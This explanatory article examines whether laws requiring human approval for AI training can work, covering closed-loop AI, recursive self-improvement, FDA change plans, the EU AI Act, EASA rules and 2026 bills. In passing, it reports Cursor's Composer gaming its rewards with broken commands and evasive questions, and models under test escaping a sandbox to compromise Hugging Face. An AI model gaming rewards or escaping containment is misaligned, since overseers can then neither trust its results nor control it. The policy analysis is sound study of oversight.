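# Human-in-the-loop requirements for AI learning: can rules that forbid autonomous training be enforced?

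## What is a human-in-the-loop rule for AI learning?

A human-in-the-loop rule for AI learning, or "approval rule", is a legal requirement that a person authorise some kind of learning by an AI system, either before the learning happens or before its results take effect. Such a rule targets autonomous training, in which training starts, changes course or ends in an accepted result without a human decision at that point. A group of scientists called for a similar prohibition in March 2024, and lawmakers included related bans in bills in 2026. The scope of such a rule depends on its definition of machine "learning", a word that covers several quite different processes.

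### How a model learns

The general-purpose AI systems now in wide use rest on neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and together the weights determine how the model behaves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, algorithms adjust the weights during training when the model makes mistakes, so nobody sets them by hand.

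The adjustment works in a cycle. Software shows the model some data, or gives it a task to attempt, and scores the output. An algorithm then calculates, for every weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have improved the score, and moves the weight a little in that direction. In its simplest form the step is

w_new = w_old − η × g

where w is a weight, g is the rate at which the error grows as that weight grows, and η (the learning rate) is a small number that keeps the step short. Then the cycle starts again with other data. Figures in the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) show the scale. Before any fine-tuning of this fairly small model, its developers ran through 1.2 trillion tokens (fragments of data, in text about a short word each) in 370,000 iterations. They used a refined version of the formula, with a learning rate that fell from 0.00005 to 0.000006.

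In pre-training, the first stage, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and the text itself supplies the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, and software rewards the good ones and penalises the bad ones, based sometimes on human ratings and sometimes, for mathematics or code, on an automatic check. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), a report on a very large reasoning model, describes a reinforcement learning stage in which each step used 480 problems with eight attempts at each. Those 3,840 attempts could each be up to 65,536 tokens long, so a single step could use about 250 million tokens.

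Most of this happens before release. A developer pre-trains a model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, then trains it further for particular uses, testing it between rounds until it is ready.

Online learning means updating a model's weights from new data while the model is in use. Cursor does this about every five hours with its programming assistant, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that software collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turns the users' reactions into rewards, recalculates all the weights and runs the new version through automated tests. If the results are good, Cursor puts the new version into service. Composer has learned to exploit flaws in the rewards. It issued broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training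 software discarded those examples and so never penalised them. It also put off risky edits by asking the user questions, which engineers discovered through monitoring. In both cases, people corrected the reward after Composer had learned the behaviour.

A system can also change its behaviour without changing its weights. For example, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) may write notes to a file and read them the next day. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses the word "harness" for everything around the model, including its instructions, tools, memory and control code. An agent can edit its own harness, and these edits can persist and accumulate indefinitely. In test-time training, by contrast, software updates the weights temporarily, for one query or session.

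### Open and closed loops

The general argument for an approval rule comes from Gordon Seidoh Worley's *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, a short post published on 22 March 2024 on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. It uses terms from control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots. Worley does not claim the idea is original and had been presenting versions of it to people for ten years.

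An open-loop system carries out a plan regardless of the results, while a closed-loop system observes the results of its actions and changes its behaviour in response. A toaster on a timer is open-loop, and an oven with a thermostat is closed-loop. Worley gives the example of a machine that makes paperclips. An open-loop machine may be very good at its job, but if output drops, it cannot improve itself and a person has to step in. A closed-loop machine can correct itself if its designers gave it a way to respond to what it measures.

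Worley argues that when an AI needs someone else to improve it, that person has a chance to apply human judgement. Worley compares an AI without this check to a nuclear "dead hand", a device that would launch missiles without anyone's order and is potentially far more dangerous than a system where a human makes the final decision. This argument supports limiting AI that can modify its own behaviour without a training process that includes a human. Worley expects the limit to take the form of a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop, especially AIs that improve themselves or train other AIs.

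*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* lists problems with its own proposal and claims only that the moratorium "perhaps makes us 20% safer". Worley gives no calculation for the figure and does not define what it is a percentage of. It is best read as a hunch that the moratorium would help somewhat.

Readers questioned the definition. One commenter pointed out that factories have run closed-loop controllers with neural networks since the mid-1990s, and that self-driving cars, drones and advanced heating systems work on the same principle. A ban on closed loops, read literally, would cover all of them. Another commenter proposed a tighter test, under which a loop is closed only if an evaluation of the results against some goal becomes an input. Under that test, the ban would not cover a chatbot that merely rereads its own earlier text. Others complained that the proposal makes AI safer by crippling it.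 Worley answered that this was the intention, and presented the proposal as a way for governments to trade some capability for some safety, not as a recipe for safe AI.

### The red line of 2024

Scientists from several countries had agreed on a similar rule eleven days earlier in Beijing, at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The first red line in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that no AI system should be able to replicate or upgrade itself, or create new systems of similar or greater ability, "without explicit human approval and assistance".

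The wording is stricter than a duty to ask permission because it covers the capability itself, whether or not a system ever uses it. "Assistance" requires a person to take part in the work, so a signature alone would not be enough. IDAIS also called on governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and said developers should have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines.

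### Recursive self-improvement, and why supporters want a stopping point

Both proposals are motivated by the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each improvement helps produce the next. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design ever better machines. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces a stricter definition to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who required that the improvement increase the capacity to improve and not just performance at some task.

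The word "self" in "self-improvement" misleads people. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, defines the term purely by structure, as AI development that feeds back into AI development. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise notes that no single program has to rewrite its own code. On this broad reading, weak loops are arguably running already, since AI systems help to write research code and design chips. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) for an AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and writes that "We are not there yet".

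The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* distinguishes an "easy" form, in which AIs replace human researchers and build other, better AIs, from a "hard" form, in which a system redesigns itself and keeps its memories and goals. A law that bans only the hard form might forbid something neural networks cannot do, while still allowing one model to train the next. IDAIS closed that gap by covering new systems as well as copies.

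Supporters fear that AI development will move too fast for the people responsible for it to oversee. Suppose model A does most of the work of building model B, B builds C, and each is a better engineer than the last, so the cycles get shorter. A flaw in A's goals may pass into B in a form that is harder to find, and by the time anyone notices it in C, D is already in training. Anthropic says the rare misbehaviour of present models could compound as they build their successors, "until we lose control of them". Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, add that governments might miss new threats because capabilities would grow faster than anyone could test and respond. If approval is compulsory, C is not built until someone has reviewed B, and the process waits if that person has concerns.

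This is a reason to have a stopping point, but it doesn't show that anyone would use it well. A manager with a competitor close behind may approve everything. There may also be no runaway process to stop. Genewein and colleagues think self-improvement could fizzle out because evaluation methods fail to keep pace, or because each round needs far more resources than the last. Supporters can accept both points and still want the rule, because if progress is slow, a few approvals would delay it very little.

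### Four blanks to fill

The rule "no learning without human approval" is too vague for a developer to obey or break until its drafter specifies which learning it covers, which human must approve it, what counts as approval, and when approval must be given.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) places the changes that might count as learning on a scale. Some improve the system's behaviour within one task and then disappear, some carry over into later interactions, and the deepest alter the procedures that produce and judge future changes. A rule that covers only weights doesn't follow this scale, because it includes a temporary adjustment for one user but misses a lasting rewrite of an agent's memory. Clymer and colleagues also distinguish agents that improve AI algorithms from a model that keeps a fixed algorithm but trains on data it has generated. A rule about weights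 would apply to the model at every round of training, but to the agents' discoveries only once someone trained a model with them.

A human-in-the-loop rule needs to specify which human it means. In Cursor's cycle, thousands of people may contribute to each new version of Composer, since their reactions become its rewards, yet none of them has decided anything about its training. If supplying the score were enough, almost every chatbot trained on human ratings would already comply. The human in the rule must have authority to refuse, and could be the engineer who starts the run, a safety officer, the board or an official outside the company. The choice matters because these people know different things and answer to different employers.

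Chen and colleagues call a system "human-in-the-loop" if a person reviews each change, and "human-on-the-loop" if an automatic signal drives the improvement while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the work in their survey is on-the-loop. A statute that required a person to review each change would therefore ban the field's normal practice, along with the closed loops that worry the statute's supporters. Clymer and colleagues noted in 2025 that the criteria for meaningful approval were still unclear.

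Two systems from November 2026 place their checks after training. *CARE* (2026) describes customer-service agents whose software finds errors, traces their causes and retrains the model automatically, with checks only before the new model goes into production. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) describes a similar security program, which runs four stages automatically in an isolated environment but releases no model to users without human approval. The security program would satisfy a rule that requires human approval for release but violate one that requires it for training. Neither rule addresses a problem its developers ran into, when an automatic file migration changed the weights in service halfway through an experiment without any action by an operator.

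### Five levels of approval

The blanks come together in one practical choice, the level at which the person sits.

| Level | What the person approves | How often the decision comes up |
|---|---|---|
| Each update | One small change to the weights | 370,000 times in the main training of the STEP3 model |
| Each batch of data | A collection of examples or user reactions, before the model trains on it | About every five hours at Cursor |
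| Each training run | One continuous computation, from start to saved result | Once in weeks or months for a large pre-training run |
| Each successor model | A new model built partly or wholly with an earlier one's help, before it goes into use | Once per model |
| Each research programme | A goal, a budget and limits within which AI systems run many experiments | Once per programme |

Approving each update would take far too long. At one minute per decision, the 370,000 updates of the STEP3 model would take one person about 770 eight-hour days, or three working years. The reviewer would also learn almost nothing, because a list of tiny changes to billions of numbers does not show what the model has learned, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood. People can at least read or sample a batch of data. A training run has a purpose,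 a size and a starting time, so it is the lowest level at which a manager could approve or reject a recognisable project.

At the levels at the top of the table, people make few decisions, and each one covers a lot of work. Anthropic reports an experiment from April 2026 in which agents running on Claude worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents designed every experiment themselves, working for 800 cumulative hours and using about $18,000 of computing. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected results, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week, but the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. A rule requiring approval at the level of the programme would have involved one human decision, made before the agents started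 work.

The levels are also less separate than they look in the table. In conventional development, a company collects data for months, trains for weeks and releases a model a few times a year, so approving each successor seems like a light duty. At Cursor, one five-hour cycle includes a batch of data, a training run and a new model that learned from its predecessor's sessions. Approving each successor there would require a decision four or five times a day, including at night.

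## Where does the law already restrict unsupervised learning?

Cursor can deploy a retrained Composer every five hours because a programming assistant doesn't need a regulator's permission. Medical devices and aircraft do, and their regulators have had to decide what happens to that permission when a product keeps learning. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers agree on certain changes with it in advance. The European Union's AI Act will take a similar approach to a wider range of systems, while the EU's aviation regulator doesn't allow online learning at all.

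### Medical devices

A 2019 FDA discussion paper distinguished locked algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes through a defined learning process, so it might pass a scan as normal in March and flag an identical one in June. The distinction concerns the product in clinical use, and even a locked algorithm may have learned from millions of images before its maker froze the weights.

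The FDA authorises a device on evidence about a particular version. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that, by default, a maker must file a new marketing submission to modify the device significantly. A maker knows when it is about to release a new version of a locked algorithm, but it may discover a significant change in an adaptive one only after the change has happened.

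A predetermined change control plan is meant to solve this problem. Congress gave such plans a basis in statute in 2022, and FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) notes that they may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time. FDA (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

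- The description of modifications sets out the specific changes that the maker intends.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, validate and implement them.
- The impact assessment weighs their benefits and risks and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the maker can carry out the listed changes without further submissions. The August 2025 version of the guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, keeps this arrangement. King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, which discusses a parallel draft for devices of all kinds, explains that a plan becomes part of the marketing authorisation and should contain only a few specific changes that the maker can verify. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*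 (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance for AI devices also covers labelling and quality control, and includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission.

A hypothetical company sells software that flags suspected bleeding in CT scans of adults' heads. The FDA authorised it on evidence that it catches 90% of bleeds, but the company expects it to do less well on images from new types of scanner. Its original application therefore described one modification, retraining on images from new scanners, and committed the company to a protocol. Radiologists will label the new images, and engineers will retrain the model and test it on 400 scans with confirmed bleeds not used for training. If the retrained model finds at least 360 of the bleeds and raises no more false alarms than before, the company may release it. Otherwise, hospitals keep the old version.

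A year later the company retrains the model, which finds 366 of the bleeds. Engineers file the results, the company updates the labelling and tells hospitals what has changed, and its staff watch for a rise in missed cases. The company submits no new application to FDA. If the company then finds that the software also seems to work on children, it cannot release that version under the plan. The FDA Group, a consultancy, lists new patient populations among the changes unsuited to such a plan, along with fixes for safety problems or recalls and changes that may need new clinical data. The company also could not lower the pass mark to 350 after a disappointing test, because FDA authorised the protocol as well as the product.

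The more often a company can try, the more likely it is that a version below the pass mark will pass by luck. A version that catches only 88.5% of bleeds has about a one in five chance of catching the required 360 out of 400. If the company tests five such versions, each on fresh scans, the chance that at least one passes is about two in three. At Cursor's pace, it would make more than thirty attempts a week. A protocol for frequent updates therefore needs a limit on attempts, or at least a record of the failures.

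On the scale of approval levels, FDA approves something close to a research programme, with a goal, limits and tests. A plan can cover updates that software makes automatically, so nobody has to approve individual training runs. FDA therefore permits an adaptive algorithm if its maker can describe the range of adaptation narrowly enough for a reviewer to judge it beforehand.

It is harder to tell how well makers keep to their plans. FDA can inspect a company's files, and it can treat a device with an unauthorised significant change much as it would a device that was never authorised. But the guidance gives no count of authorised plans or of makers that went beyond theirs. A software update also leaves a device looking the same from outside, so an inspector depends on the company's own version history. For now, the argument for change plans rests more on their design than on any record of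 enforcement.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring, credit scoring and border control, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, avoid trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it. These requirements apply to what the system does and don't restrict what it learns. A recruiter could review every recommendation from a hiring system, as Article 14 intends, and still have no say in a change made to its weights the night before. Article 13 does require the maker to describe any planned changes in the instructions for use, so the recruiter could at least have read about those.

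Article 15 directly addresses feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after sale, where a system's biased outputs shape the data it later learns from. Suppose a hiring system learns from the careers of people the company has hired, and an early version underrates applicants who have taken time away from work. Few of them are hired, so the next training data contains hardly any who did well, and retraining strengthens the error. The maker must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The article permits continued learning on those terms without requiring anyone to approve each round.

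Articles 3 and 43 are the closest parallel to FDA's plan. Before selling a high-risk system, the maker must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3 defines this as a change after sale that the maker did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial if the maker determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

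The hiring company's supplier could therefore document that the system will retrain each month on new personnel records, within stated limits on accuracy and on differences between groups of applicants. Retraining within those limits would need no new assessment. If the supplier began using the system to choose employees for dismissal, it would need a new assessment because the intended purpose would have changed.

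This resembles the American arrangement on paper, but makers of hiring systems, like makers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, carry out the assessment themselves. They have a reason to describe their planned changes as broadly as they can, since a broader description means fewer reassessments, and no official reads that description before the product goes on sale. An FDA reviewer, by contrast, can send back a vague plan. A European authority can demand the documents later, and a maker that has broken its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but by then the system will have been learning in use for some time.

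The duties in Articles 14 and 15 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments that came into force on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 43 is in a later section, but it has little effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply, and no evidence on compliance can exist before then.

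### Aviation

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper distinguishes online learning from offline learning, in which developers freeze the model at the end of development. EASA excluded online learning from the paper's scope and added that such applications "will not be accepted by EASA at this stage".

Aircraft systems can still improve with experience, but the learning takes place on the ground. Engineers use data recorded in operation to check whether conditions have drifted from those in the training data. If they have, the engineers can train a new version and test it before it flies. EASA's paper calls for strict version control so that only tested and approved models enter service, which in effect means that each successor model needs approval.

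EASA restricts even frozen models. At first, it will not accept models trained on labelled examples in the most safety-critical classes of software and equipment. It limits models trained without labels to still lower classes. It reasons that methods for proving such models safe are immature. A model that changes in flight would be even harder to prove safe, because the evidence would describe an earlier version.

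The concept paper also responds to a standard EU questionnaire on trustworthy AI. One question is whether developers have considered that a system might learn "novel or unusual methods to score well on its objective function", as Composer did with its broken commands. EASA answers by referring to its exclusion of online learning. That answer is insufficient in general, because a model can learn such a method during development and keep it after its weights are frozen. This is a particular concern with reinforcement learning, which Issue 02 left for a later version.

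Although the concept paper is not law, EASA's statement that it will not accept a learning system has much the same effect as a ban, because a company needs EASA's approval to fit one to an aircraft. Binding rules are on the way. EASA published draft specifications in November 2025, and 120mAGL's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a site for drone operators, reports that these also exclude online learning. In June 2026, EASA (2026) opened for comment a third version of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation in which the human may be absent during the operation. The announcement does not mention online learning, so it does not withdraw the 2024 refusal. The additions are compatible with that refusal, because a system can learn by trial and error in a simulator and then fly with fixed weights.

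### Would the same approach work for general AI?

The rules for medical devices and aircraft depend on each product having a known maker, who needs permission to sell it and keeps records that an inspector can demand. The AI Act also relies on known makers and their records, but it lets most stand-alone high-risk systems go on sale without an official's permission. Where permission is required, the maker has to show that the product is safe, so EASA could decline to approve online learning without showing that it would cause a crash. The rules also depend on the product's purpose. A bleed detector either finds a bleed or misses it, so the maker and the regulator can agree on a test before the software changes.

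General AI development has these features only in part, and the gaps depend on who is training the model and where.

| Condition | Medical device | Hosted product such as Composer | Model used only inside its developer | Open-weight model that a stranger trains further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known maker | Yes | Yes | Yes, if outsiders know the model exists | Often not |
| Permission needed before sale | Yes | No | Nothing is on sale | Nothing need be on sale |
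| Records an inspector can demand | Yes | Records exist, but access depends on the law | Records exist, but access depends on the law | Perhaps none |
| Purpose narrow enough to test | Yes | In part | Rarely | Rarely |

At large companies, identifying who trains models and getting records of the training are the smaller difficulties. Frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability, are few and well known, and they keep training records because their engineers need them. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from makers of general-purpose models and places duties on some people who modify those models, but it does not require anyone to get permission to train.

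Product law leaves a larger gap on permission, because it applies only once a product goes on the market. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. A company that uses each model to build the next may sell nothing until the last one is finished. A rule about sales would apply to that model only after the learning that worries supporters of an approval rule had taken place.

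Aviation law offers one way around this, because it regulates organisations as well as aircraft. EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, discusses AI tools that approved organisations use in their own work. If someone independently verifies everything a tool produces, the tool may need no approval of its own. If people rely on its output in a safety-related task without such a check, it should have to qualify to a standard that depends on the risk. This approach covers even software that nobody sells. Applied to AI research, it would require qualification for models whose unchecked work goes into a successor. But it works in aviation because organisations already need a regulator's approval to do business, and AI developers would first need a similar licence.

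Research ethics offers another precedent. Legal Theory Blog's *Llopis, Prastacos & Vonortas on Review Boards for AI* (2026) presents a proposal for expert boards modelled on the FDA and on the committees that review experiments on people. The boards would sort AI systems into the AI Act's risk tiers and build up precedents as the technology changed. The ethics committees are a better model for training than the FDA because they review an experiment before it starts, whether or not anyone plans to sell the result. In the United States, though, much of their authority comes from conditions on public research money, which don't apply to a company that pays for its own training runs.

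Purpose may be the hardest condition to meet. If Cursor had to write a change plan for Composer, it could easily write the protocol, since it already has rewards, automated tests and monitoring. The description of modifications would be much harder. Cursor could promise that each version will be better at programming, but the particular changes depend on how thousands of users react. Composer learned to exploit flaws in its rewards, which nobody had planned, and a reviewer could have approved the plan in good faith and so authorised the cycle in which this happened. The plan's monitoring might have caught the problem, but only afterwards.

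A model that writes, programs, gives medical advice and helps to train other models has no natural list of things to test. According to mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA's proposed new concept paper covers AI built for specific jobs and states that artificial general intelligence "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". That is enough to keep such a system off an aircraft, but a frontier developer can still train one without a certificate.

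## What would the bans proposed in 2026 forbid, and what would escape them?

Product law doesn't stop a company from training a model it never sells, so some lawmakers wrote bills in 2026 that would restrict development itself. In the US Congress, Representative Ro Khanna planned a ban on self-improving AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a moratorium in California, and the MP Alex Sobel introduced a superintelligence bill in the British parliament. None had become law by early December. Only Khanna's is clearly an approval rule, because it would allow self-improvement once a federal agency approved it.

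### Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

Khanna, a California Democrat, gave CNBC a summary of the bill in September, before introducing it. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban models that recursively self-improve and models that, without human involvement, change their basic goals or the controls that confine them and switch them off. Both bans would last until the federal government had safeguards in place and an agency "approves the activity".

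This is stricter than a rule that only requires a human's approval. A company's chief scientist could sign off every step of a self-improvement project and still break the law, because permission has to come from the government. It is less clear how much one permission would cover, since "the activity" could mean a single training run or a year-long research programme.

The agency would license the training and deployment of models, focusing on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab and report directly to the agency. Employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system.

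These penalties may not cover an engineer who leaves every safeguard on but starts an unapproved self-improvement experiment inside the lab. The engineer would have broken the ban, but would face one of the criminal penalties Stan lists only if running a model internally counts as deploying it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar's bill would forbid any person or entity from developing or deploying superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill's official summary, defines superintelligence by what a system can do. A system qualifies if its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

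This ban would apply to a sufficiently capable model even if its developers had approved every training run, but not to a weak program that retrained itself every night. The ban's definition may also cover models already on sale. One frontier model can now write software, solve university mathematics and translate contracts about as well as many people who do so for a living. The summary does not specify how many tasks make a "broad range", or whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert.

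The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency is running and has set rules and a process for reviewing models. The summary lists no exceptions and does not define "advanced". The pause would cover supervised training of advanced models as well as autonomous training. Afterwards, a company could presumably use AI to improve AI as long as the result stayed below superintelligence and passed the agency's review.

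A person who violated or tried to circumvent the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company would face the bill's "corporate death penalty", which means forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

Sanders' office justified the bill by citing recent incidents in which AI models escaped human control. OpenAI, for example, disclosed in July that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In MeriTalk's account, none of the incidents involved a model that retrained itself. They are evidence for stronger containment but only indirectly support a limit on learning.

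MeriTalk dates the bill's introduction to 3 September 2026, while *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that lawmakers unveiled it on 23 September. If the bill has not passed when the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Sobel's bill in Britain

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill also defines the systems it would ban by what they can do. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes the definition, which covers systems that can seriously damage national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would create new criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and would require the government to seek a worldwide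 ban. Pinsent Masons mentions no exception for systems whose development a human has approved.

Sobel told parliament that superintelligent AI would be capable of improving itself, but the quoted definition does not include self-improvement. The bill could still cover it through controls on precursors, meaning developments that lead towards superintelligence. A ban based on ability needs something like those controls, because developers learn what a model can do mainly by testing it after training, when the forbidden system already exists. Sanders and Casar deal with this by having their agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which assumes that people still control it.

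The bill is unlikely to pass. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons notes that such bills very rarely become law, because parliament has little time for them and the government seldom supports them.

### California's moratorium

McNerney's bill, SB 11, was part of a package that California lawmakers introduced on 7 December 2026. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a "temporary moratorium on self-improving artificial intelligence". Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), which reviews two other bills from the same day, calls SB 11 "an outright moratorium". On these descriptions, the bill would temporarily forbid self-improvement even if a human had approved it. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reports that the pause would apply to developing the technology, which would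 include work inside a company. The article doesn't give the length of the pause or mention any exceptions or penalties.

Another McNerney bill would require outside evaluators to oversee AI development continuously. This would bring a human closer to the loop, but evaluators can oversee development without having the authority to refuse it. Two other bills, AB 1 and SB 27, would regulate self-improvement without banning it. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027.

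### Appeals without legal force

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal announced at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. One of its examples is a ban on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. This follows the IDAIS red line of 2024 but drops the requirement that humans also assist. Both would permit self-improvement with human approval.

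The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, chose a different condition. Its statement of 28 September, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), endorsed a request by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, for countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, "until the research to make it safe has been done". Under this wording, neither a company's manager nor a regulator could lift the limit by approving a project. The limit would end when researchers had found how to make recursive self-improvement safe, and Brakel does not say who would judge whether they had.

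### Two meanings of self-improvement

Khanna's ban and McNerney's moratorium both depend on the meaning of "recursive self-improvement". One Focal News article describes it as AI improving itself without human intervention. Another from the same day, *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026), describes it as the process by which AI models build future AI models.

A law could adopt either meaning. The narrow one applies only when no human intervenes, so a company could escape the ban by having an engineer take part. The broad one applies whenever models build models, even if an engineer takes part, so the ban could stop much of what frontier developers already do.

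The table applies both meanings to seven cases. It also applies to the same cases the original proposal in *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, which would restrict AI that modifies its behaviour without a training process that includes a human.

| Case | Closed-loop ban | Narrow meaning: no human intervention | Broad meaning: models build models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot keeps notes about its user | Probably covered | Unclear | Allowed |
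| A shop's recommender retrains every night on the day's clicks | Covered | Covered if read literally | Allowed |
| A person starts a trial-and-error run, and software scores the attempts | Depends on whether starting it is enough | Depends on whether starting it is enough | Allowed, unless the scorer is an AI model |
| An agent edits training code, and a person merges the edit | Allowed | Allowed | Covered |
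| A model writes training data for its successor | Allowed if a person selects the data | Allowed if a person selects the data | Covered |
| A factory controller adapts to its machinery | Covered | Covered if read literally | Allowed |
| A hobbyist's agent tunes a small model overnight | Covered | Covered, unless the small model is not "itself" | Covered |

The superintelligence bills would restrict systems based on how capable they are, regardless of how they learned. The recommender, the factory controller and the hobbyist's small model would be legal, and the other cases would depend on the model's capability.

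#### The chatbot and the recommender

A chatbot with memory has fixed weights, but its notes change how it behaves. Worley cites such a system as one that looks open-loop but is closed-loop. Under one reader's proposed tighter test, a note that the user owns a dog would not close the loop, but a note that the user disliked a long answer would, because it records a judgment of an earlier result. The same file could contain both notes, so a regulator would have to read them to tell which kind of system it was.

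The recommender fits the narrow definition almost perfectly, because it gets better at its job every night without human intervention. But it doesn't get better at improving itself, since the same script retrains it however good its recommendations become. A drafter who wanted to exclude it could define "recursive" to require that an improvement help produce later improvements.

#### The trial-and-error run

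In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer might choose the problems and the scoring program, start the run, and leave software to judge every attempt for three weeks. If starting the run counts as human intervention, almost any automated project complies, since somebody has to start it. Anthropic's April experiment would comply too, although agents did all the work after the start. If starting the run doesn't count, the ban would stop most reinforcement learning, including runs that teach a model only school algebra.

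How answers are scored also matters. A program that compares answers with a key is not an AI model, but essays have no key, so developers often use a second model to score them. Because that model helps build another, the broad meaning could cover the run, even though the engineer's work is the same in both cases.

#### The merged edit and the successor's data

An agent might propose a change to the training code that makes every later run 10% faster, and an engineer might read the description and "merge" the change, which means accepting it into the shared code. The narrow meaning permits this, and would still permit it if agents wrote all the code and engineers accepted every edit. That would be close to what supporters of a ban fear, which is one model doing most of the work of building the next. The broad meaning covers this process, but it would also cover a company whose engineers used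 an AI assistant to fix a typo in the same code.

A model that writes training data may have even more influence. Suppose it produces ten million practice problems with worked solutions, and people then approve and run the training. People have made every decision a rule requires, but the successor has learned from the earlier model's solutions, including any errors nobody found. A rule that covers only training runs would not apply to the writing of the data, where those errors came in.

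#### The hobbyist

The hobbyist leaves an agent running overnight to train a small model repeatedly with different settings and keep the best version. By morning the agent has made forty decisions that a person would otherwise have made. This is clearly autonomous training, though it is the least dangerous of the AI development cases. If the agent runs on a different model from the one it tunes, the hobbyist could argue that no model has improved "itself".

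The main weakness of the narrow meaning is that it could outlaw the hobbyist's unattended overnight run, while a frontier lab with thousands of agents could comply by employing someone to merge their edits. Khanna's agency would probably ignore the hobbyist, since it would concentrate on four large companies. But the summary of the ban mentions no exemption for small models, and a written one would be safer than relying on an agency's priorities.

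### The five problems Worley admits

*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* lists five problems with its own proposal. Better wording in the law can solve some of them, but not all.

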